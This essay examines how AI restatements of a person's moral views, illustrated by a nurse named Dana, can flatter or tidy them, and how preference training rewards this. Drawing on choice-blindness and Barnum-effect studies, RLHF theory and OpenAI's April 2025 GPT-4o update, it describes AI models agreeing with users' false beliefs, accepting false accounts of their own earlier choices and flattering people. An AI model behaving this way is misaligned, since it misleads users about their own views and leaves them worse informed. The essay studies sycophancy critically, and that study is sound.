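People can also approve the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, choice blindness, in 2005. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants saw pairs of women's faces, chose the more attractive one in each pair, and then held its photograph while explaining the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. They missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the face they had rejected had.

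*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) did the same with moral opinions. The experimenter stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and half rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then a strip of paper carrying the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a version in which two statements had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now appeared to have agreed that such an action is not permissible.

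Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. A few more said afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed they had done so. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others. People with a strong opinion on the particular statement were better at it, but they still missed 31% of reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

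*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the experiment to the kind of work that produces data for preference training. Each of 50 annotators compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. The annotators failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

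Suppose that half of a model's restatements reverse the person's view, and that people always accept the faithful ones. The last column gives a rough estimate, based on these rates, of the probability that an accepted restatement is faithful.

| What the researchers swapped | Missed at the time | Chance that an accepted restatement is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Current moral issues | 51% | 66% |
| Moral principles | 66% | 60% |
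| Faces | 87% | 53% |
| AI answers | 91% | 52% |

If no one were asked, the chance that a restatement is faithful would be 50%. A yes about a moral issue is some evidence that it is faithful, but a yes about a text the person barely cares about is almost none. A no is much more informative, given the calculation's assumption that people seldom reject a faithful account by mistake.

Dana can scroll up and compare the reply with what she wrote, whereas the experimenters in these experiments hid the original. But the model changed her view much less than a reversal would, and a small change is probably harder to spot. "She tells the truth when it serves people" sounds like something she might have said.

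Some people who accept a restatement may also have noticed that it is wrong. In Wu's study, 40% of annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a final questionnaire although they had not objected to any of them. Some justifications fitted the annotator's original answer, which suggests that the annotator remembered it but did not object. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by telling people that there was no hurry and that nobody would judge their views. Objecting is harder for Dana because the chatbot has just been kind to her about her father.

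Asking a model to confirm the restatement doesn't solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, but some depended on having their earlier reasoning in view. When the first reply contained only a bare choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In a separate condition, the user described the choice correctly and then insisted that the other answer was much better. The median model agreed 91.4% of the time. If Dana approves a wrong summary, the model's agreement with her is very little evidence that the summary is accurate.

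### The Barnum effect

A person can also accept a restatement because it would fit almost anyone. In what psychologists call the Barnum effect, people take general, often flattering descriptions to be specifically about them. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student the same typed personality sketch, with the student's own name on it. Most of its 13 statements came from an astrology book. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report that the students rated the sketch's accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

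One of the statements was that the student sometimes had serious doubts about having done the right thing. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted it, and Dana would have too. The statement may well have been true of all of them, but Forer objected that an examiner learns nothing from their agreement with it. Almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree, and people differ in how strong each trait is and how much it matters compared with the others. A summary that says Dana values honesty and compassion is true but uninformative for the same reason, since she is distinguished by how she ranks the two with patients and by her inability to extend that ranking to her father.

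Forer also found that people judge the whole more generously than the parts. The students accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements, yet all but one gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5. The most critical student accepted only five statements, rated the sketch 2, and still rated the questionnaire 4. Most participants in the study by Yun and colleagues made the same kind of overall judgment when they concluded that AI can understand human values.

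The Barnum effect can occur even when a description seems to come from an algorithm rather than a human expert. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants answered dummy personality questions and all received the same vague report, supposedly from an algorithm. They rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) uses the Barnum effect to explain why many Chinese social media users call DeepSeek's fortune-telling scarily accurate. Users fit plausible, general text to the details of their own lives, and those who are impressed are the most likely to post about it.

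People are more likely to accept a restatement that flatters them. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* lists positive content and a seemingly scientific source among the features that strengthen the effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people thought made-up predictions about themselves were more valid and personal when the predictions were positive. Praise can therefore make a person less likely to catch an error in the same sentence. The first reply to Dana opened by calling her view thoughtful, which may have made her more willing to accept the principle that followed.

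Unlike a horoscope, a restatement is based on what the person wrote. Many people would reject the claim that lying to a patient is wrong even when the lie comforts, so Dana's agreement with it is some evidence that it reflects her view. Her agreement with the line about care is much weaker evidence because fewer people would reject that line.

### Values cards

Researchers have sometimes treated approval as evidence that a method of restating values works. For example, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an attempt to collect values from the public that could guide how AI models behave. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

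The chatbot asked what people would pay attention to when making such a choice. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves or people they admired. It then produced a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to. The card was supposed to include only considerations that matter to the person in their own right, not as means to something else, an idea taken from Charles Taylor. Someone who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping people choose without imposing an agenda on them. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied.

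Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues offered this as evidence of legitimacy, which they defined as recognition and endorsement by the people affected. Approval is the right kind of evidence for that, but they also relied on it for a harder question, whether the process turns people with ideological views towards some other cause. Participants who opened with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else, and the researchers counted this in the method's favour. That inference looks weak after the choice blindness experiments, because people can feel well represented by a view they did not hold.

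When participants picked out cards that seemed wise for their chosen question, they picked cards written for other questions as often as cards written for that one (38% of the time in both cases). Klingefjord and colleagues concluded that the cards apply to new situations, but the same result would also appear if many cards were general enough to appeal to most people on most questions. The card format also favours coherence. A card made from Dana's interview could list what she attends to when she decides whether to tell the truth, but it would have no place for two verdicts that she can't reconcile.

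All three researchers later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which warns that after a long conversation it is hard to separate what users would have said unprompted from what a model suggested and they merely accepted. A satisfied user may have been understood or subtly manipulated, with "no clear way to tell the difference". The paper directs this criticism at methods that store values as free text or as preferences, and presents the card interviews as a promising alternative because a fixed format keeps out slogans. But a model also writes the first draft of a values card, based on a conversation with the user. The format limits what can count as a value, but it doesn't show whether that value is the user's own.

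### A better statement or a different view

Dana may still be right to prefer the model's words. People often struggle to say what they think, and hearing someone else put it well can be a relief. The writers who preferred AI paragraphs were asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, and a clear paragraph may explain it best even if it sounds a little too sure. Their own paragraphs, written for a survey, were also imperfect records of their opinions.

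Röttger and colleagues had writers answer questions about themselves, such as how confident they were, and had readers answer some of the same questions about the writers. The AI paragraphs moved readers' impressions further from the writers' own answers, which is some evidence that they did not express the writers better. This is an average, so some writers may have received a better statement than they could have written. The result also concerns how writers came across, and a paragraph could get someone's confidence wrong while explaining their reasons well.

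In a more direct test, a researcher would ask Dana about new cases before she saw any restatement: a patient who is also an old friend, a father who has asked to hear everything, and a family that wants to hide a diagnosis. Other people would then try to predict her answers, some from her original three remarks and some from the restatement. If the restatement led to better predictions, it would have captured something she believed but hadn't managed to say. If it led people to predict a firm answer where she had said she didn't know, it would have replaced her view with a neater one.

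The order matters, because accepting a restatement can change the person. Wu cites experiments in which people came to prefer faces they had wrongly been told they chose, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If Dana still agreed with the line about care a week later, the model might have understood her, or she might have come to believe it after reading it. The test also can't help much where she had no view to begin with, because the predictions would have nothing to match.

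A simpler comparison would at least show whether Dana's approval is good evidence that a principle is hers. The researcher could offer her several principles that would each connect her two verdicts: that honesty is a form of care, that patients need the truth to make decisions, or that a nurse speaks for a hospital and a daughter doesn't. If Dana would have answered "yes, exactly" to whichever one she saw first, her answer is no reason to think that any of them is hers.

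## How preference training rewards both errors

On its own, Dana's "yes, exactly" affects only her summary, but developers collect many choices like hers and train models to produce more of what people choose. If people tend to choose answers that flatter them or tidy their views, training can make both errors more common.

### From choices to rewards

A typical preference dataset contains prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a rater preferred. From these choices, the reward model learns to give any answer a number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects these rewards to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

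P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A bias towards agreeable answers enters at this step. Suppose raters compare an agreeable answer with a candid one that is equally good in other respects, and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. The reward model fits those choices by giving the agreeable answer about 0.2 more reward.

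Developers then train the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In the idealized solution, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means that training favors high-reward answers more strongly. If the model began by giving agreeable and candid answers equally often, it would give agreeable ones 55% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20. So a slight preference for agreement among raters could produce a model that nearly always agrees.

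### When training increases sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training, makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy as agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealized setting, training increases it exactly when agreement correlates positively with e^(β × reward) among the answers the model gave before training, where β grows with the strength of training. Under light training, agreeing answers must therefore earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough.

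Light preference training can make a model agree less even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth. Differences in Bradley-Terry reward correspond to log-odds, and on that scale the strong preference against agreement in the tenth comparison outweighs the weak preferences for it in the other nine combined.

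Shapira and colleagues checked the condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but agreement earned more on average for roughly 30% to 40% of them. The researchers then tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement earned more and fell on the others.

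The theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, so it covers both whether a restatement agrees with the user and whether it adds a linking principle. But the experiments tested only agreement about facts.

### What people's choices reward

Research on this mechanism largely starts with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They showed that five AI assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. To test whether human preferences might be responsible, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage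 points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N selection, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But Claude 2 repeated them more often during reinforcement learning, and it was somewhat sycophantic before that stage began.

Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than this history might imply and depends on who chooses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

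| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, as they were when Cheng and colleagues looked for emotional validation in preference data. The moral columns, which include claims about personal conflicts, differ much more. Agreeing with a contested claim may be reasonable, so the last column is the better sign of a harmful preference. In that column, even the direction of the preference varies between datasets.

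Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the answer. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this, though the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is true, it is a particular problem for restatements, because Dana knows better than anyone whether a summary of her ethics is right but may also be the rater most swayed by flattery.

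There is less evidence that people's choices reward tidiness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train several public reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. But list formatting is different from moral coherence, and Dana's three remarks, including the doubt, would fit in a list. Their result on vagueness may be more relevant, because a restatement like "You value honesty and compassion" is similarly vague. On scientific questions, reward models favoured vague answers so strongly that they contradicted the human majority more than half the time.

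### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how acceptance can enter training directly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

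The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

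User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' view. If Dana had been in that group and had given a thumbs-up to the reply that called her thoughtful, her rating would have counted in favour of the release.

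### Changes since then

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That last change might not help Dana, because she could stay satisfied with a flattering account of her ethics for years.

Models also do some of the judging that people used to do. Claude 2's reward model already combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists, among other judging biases, a preference for confident answers over hedged ones, which would count against a summary that kept Dana's doubt.

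The written criteria that AI judges follow can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony criteria rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with criteria emphasizing a value and others with criteria emphasizing its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately more often than the second, by 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and by 3 points after 1,000 (39.9% against 36.9%).

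The researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected an effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave gaps in both directions. One of the largest gaps, 4.7 points, was for "narrative integrity". The researchers measured only whether the model agreed too readily, not whether it tidied what the user had told it, so this gap doesn't show a reward for coherent stories, even though the name suggests one.

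### Selecting a summary for Dana

An invented example applies the mechanism to restatements. Suppose a model asked to summarize Dana's view produces four kinds of text, with these made-up scores for fidelity and for the chance that she would accept each one:

| Restatement | Share of outputs | Fidelity (0–10) | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: repeats her three remarks | 40% | 10 | 60% |
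| Marked: adds a suggestion labelled as the model's | 30% | 9 | 65% |
| Tidied: "professionals owe people the truth, while families may put comfort first" | 20% | 4 | 75% |
| Tidied and flattering: her view is thoughtful, and honesty is a form of care | 10% | 2 | 85% |

The system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest acceptance. It therefore keeps a tidied and flattering version whenever there is at least one among the candidates. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being tidied and flattering, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N.

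| Candidates | Tidied and flattering version wins | Average fidelity | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.7 | 67% |
| 4 | 34% | 4.5 | 76% |
| 16 | 81% | 2.4 | 83% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 85% |

This would look like steady improvement on a chart of acceptance rates. Selection uses only the order of the rates, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't affect how often each version wins. Rates of 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% would produce the same winners. Real reward scores vary from one text to the next, so a small advantage would take more candidates to show.

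Having more candidates can help if the system also selects for fidelity. If it scored fidelity out of 100 and picked the candidate with the highest average of fidelity and acceptance, the literal version would win 87% of the time with four candidates and over 99% with 16. But someone would have to compare each candidate with what Dana said to score its fidelity, and people can give a thumbs-up without making that comparison.

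Researchers have measured several steps of this process, but in other settings. People's choices favour agreement in some datasets, and selection by reward increases sycophancy on factual questions where agreement earns more reward. Röttger and colleagues' reranking made political paragraphs more accurate but less popular with their writers, which gives some support to the assumption that more faithful summaries can be less acceptable to people. The claims that raters prefer tidier accounts of someone's ethics, and that training on their choices makes models tidy more, are inferences. The order of acceptance in the example assumes the first claim. If people prefer summaries that keep their doubts, the same selection would make summaries more faithful.

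### Rewarding good moral arguments

The closest experiment on moral text rewarded the quality of arguments instead of users' approval. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that, in each one, no action could satisfy both duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and training favoured those it judged better argued.

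The trained model gave steadier verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas from a separate benchmark, where swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it still cleared both sides of a conflict about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted users' framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

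The model's style changed in ways that resemble tidying, with "must" and "should" appearing far more often and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Of the stylistic features the researchers tracked, the reward most strongly favoured words of necessity. A model with these habits might turn Dana's "I would do it again, though I can't say why" into a statement of what daughters must do. However, words of possibility such as "might" also became more common, so the model didn't simply become less cautious. It was also arguing for assigned positions, not reporting anyone's own, and the researchers trained one small model once in each setup.

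De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's prompt. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, training a model to argue coherently could make it better at defending whatever the user already believes.

### One tendency or several

If praise, agreement and tidying came from one mechanism inside a model, suppressing one should reduce the others. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this for praise and agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's internal activity over answers that showed it, subtracted the average over answers that didn't, and treated the difference as the direction for that behaviour. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to a Qwen model's internal activity changed its rate of sycophantic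 agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the largest change in praise or in agreement with true claims averaged 1 point. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found both differences and overlap between three motives for agreeing. They prompted a Gemma model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The answers read so similarly that an AI judge identified the motive only 57.8% of the time, yet the motives were perfectly distinguishable in the model's internal activity from its middle layers onwards. But the three also shared a dominant direction and relied largely on the same components. Some of the separation may reflect the different prompts, although the motives could still be distinguished with 96.7% accuracy when the researchers removed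 the personas and relied on the situation alone.

Neither study examined tidying. Researchers could look for it by collecting pairs of faithful and tidied restatements, finding the direction that separates them, and checking whether suppressing praise also reduces tidying. It probably wouldn't, because either error can occur without the other. Preference training could still strengthen both, since it rewards the responses people choose, regardless of the mechanism that produced them. A developer who trained a model not to flatter might therefore find that it still attributes to Dana a principle she never stated.

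### Pretraining and the instruction to summarize

Tidying may not come from preference training at all. Models first learn from text, much of it edited to make conclusions follow from premises and to remove unresolved points. Summarizing also requires leaving things out, so a person summarizing Dana's views might drop her doubt too.

Some evidence points to earlier stages of training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of open models write short stories at each stage and measured how predictable the stories were to an outside model, using its average surprise at each successive piece of text. Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Surprise was 9.2% lower in one family and 24.9% lower in the other after that stage, and 7.0% and 24.0% lower after preference training. But preference training also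 changed the writing, because the stories became more familiar to each family's own fully trained model. Predictable stories aren't the same as tidied ethics, though an admission like Dana's is probably less predictable than a principle about care.

A similar comparison could settle the question for restatements. Researchers would give accounts like Dana's to the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, and count the doubts it dropped and the principles it added. At each stage they would ask once for a summary and once for a list of everything the person said, including doubts. The pretrained model would need worked examples because it can't reliably follow instructions. If the errors appeared only in the summaries, the request for a summary would be mainly responsible. If they were just as common before preference training as after it, the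 cause would lie earlier.

An increase during preference training would not show which part of the reward caused it. To find out, researchers could take one model after supervised fine-tuning and train two copies on the same pairs of restatements. One copy would be trained on the choices of the people described, who would pick the version they liked better, and the other on the choices of independent readers, who would pick the version that better matched the original account. If the first copy tidied accounts more than the second, the difference would come from rewarding acceptance, because both copies would have had the same pretraining and the same instruction to summarize.

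## What a tidied restatement does to moral reflection

People may return to a summary after the conversation ends and use it to think further. If Dana comes back to her question in a month and starts from a summary that leaves the question out, she may find nothing to work on.

### How inconsistency leads people to revise

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argue that people often change their moral views because they notice that they have judged similar cases differently. They call this consistency reasoning. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) retells their main example. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The mother felt for him but reluctantly decided to give him up, because the Nazis would kill her family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she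 would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in hiding. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family resolved to save Jan.

The mother had not strictly contradicted herself, since her two judgments concerned different people. Campbell and Kumar call such judgments practically inconsistent, meaning that if the two cases were the same case, the judgments would lead to incompatible actions. Dana's verdicts fit this description, because she could not have followed both if her father had been on her ward.

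Paulo sets out the process in five steps, using Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving far away. Many people think they must save the drowning child, even if it ruins a new suit, but that it is permissible to spend their spare money on luxuries instead of feeding the starving child.

1. The person judges each case quickly and intuitively.
2. They notice that the cases look alike, and they propose a difference, such as distance.
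3. If distance doesn't strike them as morally relevant, the inconsistency becomes uncomfortable and they want to resolve it.
4. They either revise the judgment they are less sure of or propose another difference.
5. They test the new difference on a new case. If someone says that only one person can save the drowning child, Singer adds bystanders who do nothing and asks whether the duty has gone away.

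Dana is at the fourth step. She has looked for a difference between her father and her patients and hasn't found one. The model's first reply, that she tells the truth when it serves people, gives her a difference but skips the fifth step. Testing that difference on a patient whom the truth would only frighten would have shown that it conflicts with her rule.

The argument against tidying follows from the third step. Discomfort at the inconsistency keeps the search going, so a text that hides the inconsistency removes a reason to continue. In *Precis of A Better Ape*, Kumar and Campbell (2023) describe something similar in whole societies, arguing that British opinion turned against slavery partly because eyewitness reports and the testimony of former slaves convinced white people that they did not differ from Africans in any relevant way. They add that segregation obscures inconsistencies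 in how people apply shared norms. A summary can obscure an inconsistency by leaving out or altering one of the two cases.

Consistency reasoning doesn't determine which judgment to give up. The mother could have concluded that the family in Oslo should surrender Marius, and Paulo points out that the outcome depends on whether she counts Jan as one of her own people. Dana might reason her way to lying to patients. If the model leaves her puzzle alone, her views won't necessarily improve, but she will have revised them herself. And if Williams is right that some moral conflicts survive reflection, a person may have finished reflecting and still be conflicted, in which case a tidied summary misreports their view rather than interrupting their reflection.

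### Whether people really revise this way

Campbell and Kumar offer thin evidence for their account. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, searched Campbell and Kumar's publications on the subject and found that they cite only three papers, all about order effects, to show that consistency reasoning changes people's opinions. In one of the experiments, people judged two cases in which someone saves five lives but one person dies. In one case the person is killed through direct physical contact, and in the other the death is a side effect and involves no contact. People were more likely to rate the two cases alike if they judged the contact case first. Campbell and Kumar infer that people saw no relevant difference and matched their second answer to their first. Rehren and Blunden reply that there are other possible explanations, such as that the first case makes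 a certain causal structure prominent and people carry it over to the second. They also doubt that such artificial dilemmas reveal much about everyday morality.

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a more direct test. In its main experiment, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and then judged them all again. In the second round, one group again saw the cases separately. Another saw each pair on one screen. A third also saw the pairs on one screen, but first reviewed their earlier answers and assessed whether these were consistent. The researchers scored inconsistency by adding up the differences between the answers to the two cases in each pair.

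| Second round | Average fall in inconsistency score | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 23% | 38% |
| Cases shown together | 38% | 52% |
| Cases shown together, after a prompt about consistency | 48% | 51% |

Showing the cases together made a significant difference to the score. Adding the prompt did not, although the result was close (p = 0.069).

These results support Campbell and Kumar's claim that people try to treat like cases alike, but they weaken the argument against tidying. People who openly recognised an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it alone, and others reduced one without recognising it. Across all groups, 30% of the inconsistencies stayed the same and 7% grew. So Dana may not resolve her conflict even if a summary mentions it, and she may still resolve it if the summary leaves it out. Having both cases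 in view helped most reliably, and a literal summary shows Dana both, unlike the model's first reply.

In the experiment, the researchers had decided beforehand that the paired cases were equivalent, whereas Dana wants to know whether hers are. She also already knows about her inconsistency, and one kind reply is unlikely to make her forget it. The argument applies better to someone who mentioned two conflicting verdicts without noticing the conflict, or to a stored profile that Dana rereads long after she has forgotten her exact words.

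### A formal version of the argument

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun's formal model of reflective equilibrium makes it possible to say more exactly what goes wrong. The process starts from a person's initial commitments. It selects the theory that best suits them, adjusts the commitments to the theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes. At each point it scores the combination of commitments and theory on three things:

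- account, or how well the theory fits the commitments the person now holds;
- systematicity, or how much the theory covers with few principles;
- faithfulness, or how well the person's current commitments respect the initial ones.

The total is a weighted sum of simplicity, fit and faithfulness. Someone can therefore give up an initial commitment to gain a simpler theory or a better fit, but this lowers faithfulness.

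This application to Dana is only an illustration. Beisbart, Betz and Brun did not design their model to assess restatements, and the scoring here is much simpler than theirs. Account is the share of her two current verdicts that the theory gets right. Systematicity is 1 for a single principle and 0.5 for a pair. Faithfulness is the share of verdicts in the starting record that she still holds. The weights are 0.4 for account, 0.2 for systematicity and 0.4 for faithfulness.

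In Dana's own record, a comforting lie to a patient is wrong, but the lie to her father was right. (She said only that she would tell it again, so calling it "right" already tidies her view a little.) In the record based on the model's first reply, the verdict on her father is the same, but a comforting lie to a patient is fine when the truth wouldn't serve them. The table gives scores for four positions her reflection could lead to.

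| Verdicts she holds | Theory | Score from her own record | Score from the tidied record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of her original verdicts | Tell the truth when it serves people | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lying was right with her father and is fine with patients | Tell the truth when it serves people | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lying was wrong with her father and is wrong with patients | Never lie to comfort | 0.8 | 0.6 |
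| Both of her original verdicts | Nurses owe patients the truth; daughters may comfort | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Suppose Dana hasn't thought of the last theory. She can keep both verdicts with a theory that gets one of them wrong, or give up either verdict for a theory that fits. When she starts from her own record, these three options tie at 0.8, which is a fair picture of being stuck. If she then thinks of the last theory, her score rises to 0.9, so continuing to look was worthwhile.

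When the process starts from the tidied record, the second option scores 1.0 at once. No other theory could improve on that, so the process ends where it began. The faithfulness score is also perfect, because the process checks her verdicts against a record that the model altered. When compared with what she actually said, the same position keeps only one of her two verdicts and scores 0.8.

The tie depends on the invented weights. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, simplicity matters so much that Dana should give up one of her verdicts even if she starts from her own record. But she could not use the scores to choose which one, because the second and third options tie at 0.95. If she starts from the tidied record, accepting comforting lies scores 1.0 and rejecting them scores 0.9, so the model's rewording would have settled whether she should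 lie to patients.

The formal model also misses one kind of error in restatements. It treats a question on which the person has no view as a blank, and filling in a blank doesn't lower faithfulness. This makes sense for reflection, since Dana would like to fill hers. But it means that "professionals owe people the truth, while families may put comfort first" would score as fully faithful, because it keeps both her verdicts and only adds a principle she never stated. To detect that error, someone would have to record her doubt as a commitment of its own.

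An added principle can also do harm later. If the model records it as a third initial commitment and Dana eventually decides it is wrong, dropping it would lower her faithfulness score by a third, and her total by about 0.13 under the first set of weights. If the model had kept the principle out of her record, she could have dropped it without lowering her score.

### What approval does to people's judgments

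Experiments have so far tested how people respond when a model approves of what they did, rather than when it restates their ethics in a tidier form. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In the first two experiments, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed it to regard the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable,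 and to be polite and empathic in both cases.

The table shows the scores of the groups that received approval minus those of the groups that received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. Repair means apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing one's behaviour.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
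| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Yet people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the approving model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

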